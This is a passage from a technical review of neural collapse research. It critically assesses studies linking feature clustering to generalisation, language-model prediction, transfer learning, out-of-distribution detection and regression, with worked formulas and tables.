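| A | 0.0001 | 100 | 128 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| B | 0.0001 | 100 | 128 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 100 | 128 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| D | 0.001 | 300 | 512 | 0.10 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| E | 0.001 | 300 | 512 | 0.07 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| F | 0.001 | 300 | 512 | 0.04 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

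In outcome 1, collapse makes no difference to test error once the settings are fixed, and in outcome 2, the network with the most collapse in each group has the highest test error. Pooling all six networks hides this, because the correlation between NC1 and test error is then 0.94 in outcome 1 and 0.89 in outcome 2, which looks like strong evidence that collapse goes with good performance.

A confounder can also hide a real benefit, as training set size could have done in Hui and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can prevent this by holding such settings fixed, but only for the settings they think of. Fixing them also makes the remaining differences in accuracy small, so detecting them takes many runs.

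### Suppressing collapse

In the most direct intervention, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a reward for spreading its features. Its validation accuracy was the same as an ordinary network's, about 78% averaged over three random seeds.

That accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation and kept the network's original first layers, which are designed for larger images. When they adapted these layers and added random crops and flips, accuracy rose to 94%, but the extra loss term no longer prevented the features from clustering. Making the term ten times stronger destabilised training. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can reach mediocre accuracy on CIFAR-10 without tight clustering, but not whether it can reach high accuracy that way.

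They also trained without weight decay, so even the ordinary network may have collapsed less than it could have. If so, the experiment compared moderate collapse with weak collapse.

Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, repeated the comparison with a different measurement. They wanted to know how well a set of points $X$ represents some other point $z$. They give every point $x$ in the set a weight $w(x)$, chosen so that the following quantity equals exactly 1 at each point of the set:

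$$\rho(z,X)=\sum_{x\in X} e^{-t\,d(x,z)}\,w(x).$$

Here $d$ is distance and $t$ sets the scale. This function, the magnitude potential, is close to 1 near the set and falls towards 0 far from it. Points in a dense cluster share their weight, so a large cluster does not overwhelm an isolated point. Torkamani and colleagues divide an example's potential with respect to its own class by its potential with respect to all the data.

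For instance, suppose two classes have one training point each, 4 apart on a line, and $t=1$. A new example between them has a ratio of 0.90 if it is 1 away from its own class's point, and 0.12 if it is 1 away from the other class's point.

The ratio does seem to be related to how a network learns each example. One measure of memorisation is how much the chance of classifying an image correctly depends on having that image in the training set. On CIFAR-100, the ratio had a rank correlation of −0.76 with this measure, while the ordinary cross-entropy loss had a weaker correlation of 0.51.

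Torkamani and colleagues then compared a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one trained using Han and colleagues' extra term. The average ratio followed nearly the same curve in both networks. They conclude that the ratio captures the structure behind generalisation whether or not collapse occurs.

Their comparison is weak evidence about test performance because they do not report the test accuracy or the collapse of either network. The networks also differ in training length and data, since the standard one trained for 400 epochs on the usual training set and the other trained for 250 epochs on 40,000 images.

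The result is more useful for interpreting the experiment by Han and colleagues, who computed the ratio from the final layer's scores, not from the features. Spread in directions that the final layer ignores does not affect the scores, so one would expect nearly identical curves if the extra term had added mostly this harmless kind of spread. To test this, one would have to measure the within-class spread only in the directions that affect the scores.

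### Flatness as an alternative explanation

Han and colleagues argue that collapse accompanies good generalisation because it leads to flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. For one example, their measure of flatness is

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2\,\left(1-\sum_c p_c^2\right)\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A smaller value means a flatter solution. They prove that under full collapse the measure goes to zero if the final weights keep growing, because the predictions become certain faster than the squared weights grow. Collapse alone is not enough, since a fully collapsed network with small weights can still make uncertain predictions.

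They then trained networks with a term that rewards sharp solutions. Validation accuracy was about 60% instead of 78% on CIFAR-10, and about 38% instead of 43% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered. By contrast, suppressing collapse changed neither the accuracy nor the flatness.

This makes flatness a better candidate than collapse, but the intervention changes more than flatness. The middle factor in the formula is large when predictions are uncertain. With two classes, it is 0.48 for a predicted probability of 0.6 and 0.02 for 0.99. The term therefore favours uncertain predictions, which directly opposes the cross-entropy loss, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy may have fallen because of this conflict rather than because the solution was sharp.

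### Forcing collapse and changing the loss

Researchers can also push a network towards collapse. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, asked whether a classifier needs a trainable final layer, and fixed that layer in advance as a simplex ETF. Han and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training can enforce collapse even when some classes have many more examples than others.

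Forcing collapse is most obviously useful when the classes are imbalanced. In ordinary training on imbalanced data, the means of the rare classes can merge, leaving the network unable to tell those classes apart. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which a penalty that induces collapse improved performance on imbalanced data. But a fixed simplex could help just by keeping the class means apart, which is NC2. An improvement would not show that shrinking each class to a point helps, or that forcing collapse helps when the classes are balanced.

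Comparing loss functions leads to a similar conclusion. Rupa cites *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) for the result that a broad family of losses has the same collapsed optimum. If two losses both lead to full collapse, any difference in test accuracy between them must have another cause. The same reasoning applies to the SGD, Adam and LBFGS networks that all collapsed on CIFAR-10 but had different test accuracies.

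### Language models

A language model is a classifier that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it, with one class per token. The conditions are very different from those in image classification. There are tens of thousands of classes, some tokens are far more common than others, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. Training error also never reaches zero, because the same text can continue in different ways.

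Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, studied collapse under these conditions. They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 29,233 distinct tokens. They used 30 architectures with between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters, and trained each model for 1, 3 or 10 epochs with one of two weight decay strengths. They analysed 230 models in total.

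Full collapse is impossible here. A simplex ETF for 29,233 classes needs at least 29,232 dimensions, and the widest model had 1,024. NC1 also fails, because different tokens can follow the same context. More than half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows about three quarters of the time. The model computes one feature vector for this opening, so the vector cannot match both the comma's class mean and another token's. The best possible prediction gives the comma a probability of about 0.75, which leaves an average loss of at least 0.56 on the token after the opening.

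Wu and Papyan therefore looked for movement towards collapse. They replaced NC2 with a measure of how evenly the class means spread over a sphere. For NC3, they measured the average alignment between weights and means, and how much this alignment varies between tokens. They call low variation uniform duality. Across the 230 models, those with lower validation loss tended to have less within-class variability, more evenly spread means, more uniform duality and closer agreement with the nearest-mean rule. Average alignment had almost no relationship with validation loss.

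Larger models and longer training improved both the validation loss and most of these measures, so model size and training length are confounders. To control for them, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model with a width of 768, changing only the random order of the training data. For each measure, the table gives the share of the variation in validation loss that it accounts for ($R^2$) and the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance.

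| Measure | $R^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| NC2, equal lengths | 0.03 | 0.487 |
| NC2, equal angles | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| NC3, average alignment | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | 0.00 | 0.978 |
| NC4 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Uniform duality is a real example of the confounding in the made-up table. It correlated with validation loss across models of different sizes, but not among models of the same size. Average alignment, by contrast, was related to the loss only when model size was held fixed.

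Wu and Papyan conclude that collapse is "possibly a factor of generalization in its own right", but the evidence for NC1 is weak. With seven tests, a common correction for chance findings requires a p-value below about 0.007, and NC1's is well above that. The p-values for the even spread of the means and NC4 are well below the threshold, and the p-value for average alignment is just below it.

Wu and Papyan measured NC4 on the validation text, so its link to validation loss may partly reflect that both describe how the model behaves on the same data. A favourable order of the training data could also improve both a model's geometry and its predictions without either causing the other. The 21 models were small and trained for only one epoch, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

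Their NC1 measure also depends on the scale of the features, which is a problem when they compare models of different sizes. For each pair of classes, it divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between the means, not the square, so doubling all the features cuts the measure to a quarter even though the geometry is the same. The class means got longer in wider models and with more training, so part of the apparent collapse could come from the change of scale.

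*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this form produced a false trend with model size, spanning two orders of magnitude, in an earlier version of the paper. The new version splits the total variance of the features into three shares that do not depend on scale: variation between contexts that precede the same token, variation between tokens within a category of similar tokens, and variation between categories.

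Abrahao applied this to 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, variation between contexts made up 79% to 91% of the total. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 69%, but its class means were unusual. The share showed no consistent trend with model size. In the Pythia family, it was 83% in the smallest model and 89% in the largest, which predicts text much better.

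Abrahao argues that the model needs this variation. If the choice between two similar tokens depends on the context, the model can vary its prediction only if the features differ between contexts. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread within the category must be at least proportional to how much information the context gives about the choice. More collapse than this would make the predictions worse. For larger categories the bound is a conjecture, but in all the models tested, categories where context mattered more had more spread between their tokens.

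Abrahao also followed Pythia models through training. The share of variance between categories rose to 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The models got better at predicting text throughout, including during the long stretch when their features became less clustered by category.

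## Does collapse help or harm transfer to a new task?

So far, the new examples have come from the classes the network trained on. People often train a network on one task (the source task) and reuse it for another (the target task), usually because the target task has few labelled examples. In linear probing, they freeze the network and train only a new final layer on its features. In fine-tuning, they continue training all the weights on the target data.

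Collapse could matter more for transfer than for generalisation because it removes the differences between examples of the same source class. The source task doesn't need these differences, but the target task might.

Hui and colleagues give an example in which the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are merged into two superclasses, animals and objects, and a network is trained to tell them apart. If the network collapses fully on new images, it maps every image to one of two points. A new classifier trained on top of the frozen network to recognise the original ten classes can give only one answer for each point, so it can be right about at most two classes, and its accuracy cannot exceed 20%. The original network may still classify every new image correctly as an animal or an object, so perfect generalisation is compatible with very poor transfer.

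This ceiling applies only if the collapse on new images is exact, which Hui and colleagues did not find in any network they measured. Whether partial collapse harms transfer has to be tested by experiment.

### Fine-tuning from checkpoints

Hui and colleagues ran two experiments close to this example. For MNIST, they trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images to distinguish odd from even digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 other images to recognise all ten digits. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 on 20,000 images to distinguish four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 others to recognise each of the eight classes. They saved copies of the network (checkpoints) during the first stage and fine-tuned each one. After fine-tuning, checkpoints with more train collapse had lower accuracy on the target task.

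The MNIST result relies on only 100 test images. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Hui and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates and reported the best test accuracy, which tends to inflate the results. The CIFAR-10 experiment is more reliable because it used 2,000 test images, which reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points at the same accuracy.

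A bigger problem is that the checkpoints with more collapse had also trained for longer. Longer training changes weights throughout the network, which could make them a worse starting point for fine-tuning whether or not the last layer collapses. The original evidence that collapse helps generalisation has the same problem.

Fine-tuning is also an indirect test of the features because it changes them. Linear probing would show more directly what information the collapsed features still contain. Hui and colleagues left out their linear probing results because accuracy was much lower than with fine-tuning. The features could have done worse because they had lost information about the original classes, but linear probing is often less accurate than fine-tuning anyway.

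### Few-shot learning with many source classes

The main evidence that collapse helps transfer comes from few-shot learning, where the target task has only a handful of labelled examples per class. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* trained image classifiers on 5 to 60 source classes and froze them. It then drew five classes at random from a set the network had never seen and fitted a new final layer to a few examples of each. It repeated this for 100 random tasks and 20 random initialisations of the network.

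When networks trained on more source classes, the features of those classes collapsed less because the source task was harder. But the features of the new classes collapsed more, and few-shot accuracy rose. This fits the paper's theorem that collapse extends to new classes if the network has trained on enough source classes. On most datasets, the new classes still collapsed much less than the source classes.

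The paper presents these results as evidence that collapse explains good transfer. But only collapse on the new classes increased with accuracy, and the networks that transferred best had the least collapse on their source classes.

Other experiments in the paper show the same divergence when the number of source classes is fixed. Smaller learning rates led to more collapse on the source classes, less collapse on the new ones and generally worse few-shot accuracy. In runs with 64 source classes, few-shot accuracy peaked shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, around when the new classes were most collapsed. Accuracy and collapse on the new classes then declined slightly, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the source classes. These findings match those of Hui and colleagues.

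### Source collapse and target collapse

The results are consistent with each other if we distinguish source collapse (NC1 on the source data, grouped by source class) from target collapse (NC1 on the target data, grouped by target class). The same difference between two images can be within-class variance for one task and between-class variance for the other.

Suppose a network has learned to separate animals from objects, and the target task is to tell cats from dogs. Its features have two coordinates. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for objects. The second is 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, and it takes the same two values for two kinds of object. Both coordinates also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

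For the source task, the within-class variance is 0.27, with 0.25 from the gap between cats and dogs and 0.02 from the noise. The between-class variance is 1, so the variance ratio is also 0.27. For the target task, the 0.25 from the gap between cats and dogs is the between-class variance and only the noise is within-class variance, so the ratio is 0.02/0.25, or 0.08. The table shows two ways further training could increase source collapse.

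| Features | Source ratio | Target ratio | Cats and dogs confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.27 | 0.08 | almost never |
| Gap ten times smaller | 0.0225 | 8 | 31% |
| Gap and noise both ten times smaller | 0.0027 | 0.08 | almost never |

In the second row, source collapse has made the target task much harder. The last row has the most source collapse but no loss of transfer, because a new final layer can scale the second coordinate back up. Partial source collapse therefore harms transfer only if the differences that the target task needs shrink relative to the noise.

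*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* reports measurements of both kinds of collapse in ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation or adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the network). The researchers then used linear probing on four target datasets: CIFAR-10, aircraft, textures and pets. Networks with more collapse on CIFAR-10 had higher accuracy on all four.

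Target collapse resembles test collapse because these networks had not trained on the target data. Its correlation with accuracy is therefore also partly a restatement of good performance. The correlation was also weaker when the researchers measured collapse and accuracy on the same target dataset. Collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect the general quality of a network's features.

The relationship was reversed for source collapse. The table shows four ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with different losses, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 with linear probing. The supervised contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. It acts on the output of an extra block, the projection head, which the researchers discarded before transfer.

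| Loss on the source task | Source NC1 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.001 | 53.96 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.20 |
| Supervised contrastive, linear head | 0.792 | 69.89 |
| Supervised contrastive, two-layer head | 2.991 | 79.51 |

Networks that collapsed less on the source task mostly transferred better, although their loss functions also differ in other ways. The network trained with squared error collapsed almost completely on the source training data but still reached 54% on the new task, where guessing would give 10%, so its features kept some of the useful differences between new images.

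The relationship also stops holding at high values of NC1. In the experiments with augmentation and adversarial training, transfer improved as source NC1 rose to about 1.0, then stopped improving. In another experiment, transfer was still improving above 2.0. An untrained network also has a high NC1, but its features separate classes poorly. Source NC1 alone is therefore not enough to pick the network that will transfer best.

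The same researchers conjecture that fine-tuning works best when it makes the target training features as collapsed as possible, but their own results count against this. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, training all the weights always produced the most collapse but gave the highest accuracy in only five. With ResNet50 on the pets dataset, linear probing gave an NC1 of 1.49 and 90.9% accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave an NC1 of 0.12 and 86.3% accuracy. Once a network has trained on the target examples, NC1 computed on them measures train collapse, so it no longer indicates how the network represents unfamiliar images.

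### Which differences survive training

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analysed which unseen classes a network can separate. Their theory covers a two-layer network after a single step of gradient descent, long before the terminal phase. With two training classes of equal size, the main part of what the network learns depends on a new input $x$ only through $\beta^\top x$, where

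$$\beta = \tfrac12\left(\bar x_1-\bar x_2\right)$$

is half the difference between the mean inputs of the two training classes. If an unseen class has mean input $\mu$, the sign of $\beta^\top\mu$ determines which training class it falls into. As $\beta^\top\mu$ gets larger in size, the features of that unseen class become more alike. Two unseen classes become easier to separate if they fall into different training classes, and harder to separate if they fall into the same one.

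The superclass example is an extreme case of this, since cats and dogs both fall into the animal class. The theory also suggests that few-shot accuracy improves with more source classes because two new classes are then less likely to fall into the same source class.

Yoo and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks with photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same class. Removing unseen classes that shared a training class with others raised this rate by an average of 2.31 percentage points more than removing the same number of classes at random. The difference ranged from −6.04 to 12.71 points and was positive in 83% of comparisons. The relevance of the training classes also mattered, as adding all the ImageNet classes to the training data had no clear advantage over adding only the related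 ones.

Target classes can also be easy to separate without being tight in every direction. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks trained without labels, for example by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image. For two classes whose means lie a distance $d$ apart, they measured only the variance along the line between the means:

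$$\tilde V = \frac{u^\top\Sigma\,u}{d^2},$$

where $u$ is the unit vector along that line and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the class in question. If we know both means exactly, an error requires a deviation of at least $d/2$ towards the other mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of this is at most $4\tilde V$.

Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four self-supervised methods for 1,000 epochs on Mini-ImageNet. The directional measure $\tilde V$ fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, while the measure that counts variance in all directions fell only modestly. When $\tilde V$ is 0.03, the error in telling two classes apart is at most 12%, however widely the features spread in other directions.

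This also allows one network to support several tasks. In an experiment with synthetic images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size, the directions that separated one property became nearly perpendicular to those that separated another. A network can then have little variance along the direction each task uses, even when the total variance within each class is large.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

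Collapse on the source task could still help a network recognise inputs that belong to none of the training classes. If the training classes occupy small regions of feature space, an unfamiliar input is more likely to land outside them. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) tries to combine this benefit with good transfer by controlling collapse separately in two parts of a network.

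They discouraged collapse in the encoder, the main part of the network, by adding a loss term that pushes each example's features away from those of its nearest neighbour. They placed a projector on top of the encoder to encourage collapse there, using two frozen layers with simplex ETF weights. They trained the networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them on eight other datasets.

The table compares the two parts with a standard network. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the target data. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network classifies as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Guessing would therefore give a detection error of 95%. ViT-T is a small vision transformer.

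| Network | Features | Source NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | standard | 0.766 | 49.54 | 94.92 |
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.175 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.393 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | standard | 1.11 | 49.42 | 97.40 |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.762 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.341 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-T | standard | 2.467 | 52.68 | 90.17 |
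| ViT-T | encoder | 5.769 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-T | projector | 2.748 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

In all three architectures, the projector collapsed more than the encoder, detected unfamiliar images better and transferred worse. Across the layers of a VGG17, more collapse on the source data also went with better detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60). In the study of target collapse, however, layers of a ResNet34 that collapsed more on the target data transferred better. The two findings are compatible because they concern collapse on different data.

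The comparison between encoder and projector is confounded because layers at different depths differ in more than collapse. The standard networks also don't fit a simple trade-off. The standard VGG17 and ResNet18 collapsed more than the corresponding encoders but were worse at detection, and the standard ViT-T had less than half the NC1 of the corresponding encoder but almost the same transfer error.

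For VGG17, much of the improvement in transfer seems to come from a change in normalisation rather than from reduced collapse. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of images, with group normalisation, which treats each image separately, and they also standardised the weights. When they kept batch normalisation but used the rest of their method, the encoder's transfer error was higher than the standard network's (51.96% against 49.54%). Yet this encoder had collapsed less (NC1 of 1.401 against 0.766), so reducing collapse was not enough to improve transfer.

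The experiment also provides some evidence on generalisation. The projector features of VGG17 and ResNet18 had collapsed much more than the features of the standard networks, but the networks with projectors had slightly higher error on new ImageNet-100 images, at 12.62% against 12.18% for VGG17 and 16.14% against 15.38% for ResNet18.

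## Collapse in regression and what causes it

The networks discussed so far choose between classes or tokens. In regression, a network predicts numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph or the torques that move a robot's joints. Each training example has a target $y$, a vector of $n$ numbers. The network again computes last-layer features $h(x)$, now with $d$ coordinates, and a linear final layer turns them into a prediction $Wh(x)+b$, with one weight vector and one constant for each of the $n$ numbers. Training minimises the squared distance between predictions and targets, plus a weight-decay penalty.

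NC1 to NC4 do not apply directly to regression. Almost every example can have its own target, so there are no classes for the features to cluster by and no class means to form a simplex. There is also no point at which training error reaches zero, because a prediction of 31.2 for an age of 31 is close but not exact.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed a regression counterpart to neural collapse, called neural regression collapse, in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*. They trained until $R^2$, the share of the variance in the targets that the predictions account for, levelled off, and used this plateau in place of zero training error.

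### Three conditions

With 2 targets and 256 feature coordinates, the final layer has only 2 weight vectors, so the features can vary in 254 other directions without changing any prediction. Neural regression collapse means that this variation disappears.

Let $\tilde h_i$ be the feature vector of training example $i$, rescaled to length 1, and let $M$ be the number of examples. The first condition is

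$$\text{NRC1} = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \lVert \tilde h_i - P_{\text{PCA}}\,\tilde h_i\rVert^2 \to 0,$$

where $P_{\text{PCA}}$ projects a vector onto the first $n$ principal components of the features, the $n$ perpendicular directions in which they vary most. Each term is the squared sine of the angle between a feature vector and this subspace, so the metric lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees. If 256-dimensional features spread evenly in every direction and there were two targets, NRC1 would be about 0.99.

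The second condition replaces the principal components with the weight vectors:

$$\text{NRC2} = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \lVert \tilde h_i - P_{W}\,\tilde h_i\rVert^2 \to 0,$$

where $P_W$ projects onto the subspace that the rows of $W$ span. NRC1 allows the features to occupy any $n$-dimensional subspace, while NRC2 requires the one that determines the predictions.

The third condition concerns the weight vectors themselves. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the targets, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ its matrix square root and $I$ the identity matrix. There must be a constant $\gamma$, between 0 and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, for which

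$$\text{NRC3} = \left\lVert \frac{WW^\top}{\lVert WW^\top\rVert_F} - \frac{\Sigma^{1/2}-\gamma^{1/2}I}{\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}-\gamma^{1/2}I\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2 \to 0 .$$

The diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ are the squared lengths of the weight vectors, and the other entries are their inner products. If the targets are uncorrelated, NRC3 requires the weight vectors to be at right angles to each other, with longer vectors for targets that vary more. Correlations between targets change these angles.

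With a single target, both fractions equal 1 and NRC3 is always zero, so Andriopoulos and colleagues leave it out in that case.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) describes both kinds of collapse as keeping a signal and suppressing noise, and the table follows this comparison. The paper also reports collapse below the last layer.

| | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
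| Variation that disappears | Within each class | Outside $n$ directions |
| Variation that remains | Between $C$ points | Up to $n$ dimensions, following the targets |
| Final weights | Match the class means | Lie in the same $n$ directions, with lengths and angles set by the target covariance |
| Simple rule that suffices | Nearest class mean | A linear function of the features |

The last row holds automatically for last-layer features in regression, because the final layer is linear. The main difference, in the second row, is that a fully collapsed classifier gives all training examples of a class the same features, while a fully collapsed regression network can still give every example different features. NRC1 and NRC2 therefore do not imply that the network has lost any information about the targets.

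### The 2024 experiments

Andriopoulos and colleagues looked for the three conditions in six datasets. Three come from simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine, where the network learns to imitate a well-trained controller. Two come from CARLA, a driving simulator, where the network learns from a human driver. The last is UTKFace, which contains face photographs labelled with age.

| Dataset | Targets | Examples | Network |
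|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | 2 joint torques | 1,000 | Fully connected |
| Swimmer (chain-like robot) | 2 joint torques | 1,000 | Fully connected |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 joint torques | 10,000 | Fully connected |
| CARLA 2D | Speed and steering angle | 600,000 | ResNet18 |
| CARLA 1D | Speed | 600,000 | ResNet18 |
| UTKFace | Age | 25,000 | ResNet34 |

The fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 256 units, and the ResNets had 512 last-layer features. The team trained with stochastic gradient descent and without data augmentation, using two or three random seeds. The ResNets trained for 100 epochs, and the robot networks trained for far longer, up to 1.5 million epochs on Reacher.

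The features collapsed in all six datasets. After brief training, the first $n$ principal components accounted for almost all the variance of the features. NRC1 and NRC2 fell as training progressed.

The evidence for NRC3 is weaker because the researchers chose $\gamma$ after training, as the value that minimised NRC3 for the final weights. With two targets, as in Reacher, Swimmer and CARLA 2D, a rescaled $WW^\top$ has only two free numbers, and adjusting $\gamma$ can match one of them within limits, so there is little left to test on these datasets.

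NRC3 is especially easy to satisfy on CARLA 2D. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Basnet and colleagues, 2025) gives eigenvalues of 209 and 0.024 for the dataset's target covariance, which are roughly the variances of speed and steering angle. After rescaling, the matrix that NRC3 compares with $WW^\top$ has an entry close to 1 for speed and at most 0.011 for steering. Any final layer with a much longer weight vector for speed than for steering comes close to matching this matrix.

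Hopper is a harder test because it has three targets, and the fit there looks poor. In Andriopoulos and colleagues' plots, NRC3 seems to stay above 0.1 even for the best $\gamma$. Three orthogonal weight vectors of equal length would score about 0.02, even though they ignore the target covariance. The paper's statement that all three conditions appear across the datasets is therefore too strong for NRC3.

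### A little weight decay is enough

Andriopoulos and colleagues then compared weight decay values of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.01 on Swimmer. They report no collapse at zero, but all three conditions emerged at values slightly above it. The same change occurred on CARLA 2D. They concluded that even very weak regularisation causes the geometry.

The length of training helps explain why so little weight decay is enough. In directions that do not affect the loss, only weight decay shrinks a weight, multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, as it does the sum of a classifier's weight vectors. On Swimmer, the learning rate $\eta$ was 0.01 and an epoch took four steps. With a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.00005$, such a weight would keep 99.8% of its size after 1,000 epochs, an ordinary length for a run, but only 14% after a million.

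Rangamani and Unal needed more weight decay for collapse in shorter runs. They trained ResNet18 for 250 epochs on a CARLA dataset of 50,000 images. Networks with a weight decay of 0.0005 or less fitted the training data well but did not collapse, while a network with 0.005 did. They also note that at low weight decay NRC1 can hold without the features and weights aligning.

In an appendix, Andriopoulos and colleagues report a small amount of collapse even without weight decay, so the boundary at zero weight decay is less sharp than it first seems. They attribute this collapse to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights.

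### The unconstrained features model for regression

To explain these results, Andriopoulos and colleagues used the unconstrained features model, which treats the features as free variables. Its loss for regression is

$$\frac{1}{2M}\lVert WH+b\mathbf 1^\top-Y\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2M}\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the features of the $M$ training examples and the columns of $Y$ are their targets. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, justify penalising $H$ instead of the earlier layers' weights by noting that, for bounded inputs, small weights keep the features small too.

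The solution depends mainly on the product of the two penalties, $c=\lambda_H\lambda_W$. A single target with standard deviation $\sigma$ shows why. The best constant $b$ is the mean of the targets. If the network then predicts a fraction $s$ of each example's deviation from that mean, the average squared error is $(1-s)^2\sigma^2$.

To make this prediction as cheaply as possible, all the features should lie along the weight vector. Let the weight vector have length $\omega$, and let each feature vector be $\alpha$ times the example's deviation, so that $\alpha\omega=s$. The two penalties add up to

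$$\tfrac12\left(\lambda_H\alpha^2\sigma^2+\lambda_W\omega^2\right)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\lambda_H\lambda_W}\;\alpha\omega\sigma=\sqrt c\,\sigma s .$$

The inequality holds because the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. The network can reach equality by balancing the size of its features against the size of its weights. What remains is to choose $s$ to minimise

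$$\tfrac12(1-s)^2\sigma^2+\sqrt c\,\sigma s, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=1-\frac{\sqrt c}{\sigma}\quad\text{if } c<\sigma^2 .$$

If $c$ is greater than $\sigma^2$, the best share is zero. Any attempt to predict the target then increases the penalties more than it reduces the error, so the network always predicts the mean.

With several targets, the same calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of $\Sigma$. These eigenvectors are combinations of the targets that are uncorrelated with each other, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$ are their variances. If $c$ is smaller than every eigenvalue, the theorem of Andriopoulos and colleagues gives all the solutions:

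$$W=\left(\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}\right)^{1/4}\left(\Sigma^{1/2}-\sqrt c\,I\right)^{1/2}R,\qquad H=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H}}\;W^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}(Y-\bar Y).$$

Here $\bar Y$ repeats the mean target in every column, and $R$ is any $n\times d$ matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Changing $R$ only rotates the arrangement within the feature space.

All three conditions follow from these formulas. The features are combinations of the weight vectors, which gives NRC1 and NRC2. Multiplying $W$ by its transpose gives $WW^\top=\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}\,(\Sigma^{1/2}-\sqrt c\,I)$, which is NRC3 with $\gamma=c$. The theorem also shows that the loss landscape is benign, as in classification.

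If $c$ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, the solution drops every direction whose variance is below $c$. The features then occupy fewer than $n$ dimensions. If $c$ exceeds all the eigenvalues, the features and weights are all zero. When $j$ eigenvalues are at least as large as $c$, the 2025 paper by Andriopoulos and colleagues gives the training error as

$$\text{training MSE}=j\,c+\sum_{i>j}\lambda_i .$$

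Each direction that survives contributes an error of $c$, and each one that the solution drops contributes its full variance.

Classification with squared error fits the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues had already solved that case, and the regression proof uses one of their lemmas. The features in the formula depend only on the target, so examples with the same label have the same features, which is NC1. For $C$ equally common classes with one-hot labels, the nonzero eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ all equal $1/C$, so a penalty strong enough to remove one direction removes all of them. In regression the eigenvalues usually differ, so a network can fail to predict some of its targets while still predicting others.

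### An example with two targets

The table shows the solution for four values of $c$ when the two targets are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 0.04 (standard deviations 1 and 0.2).

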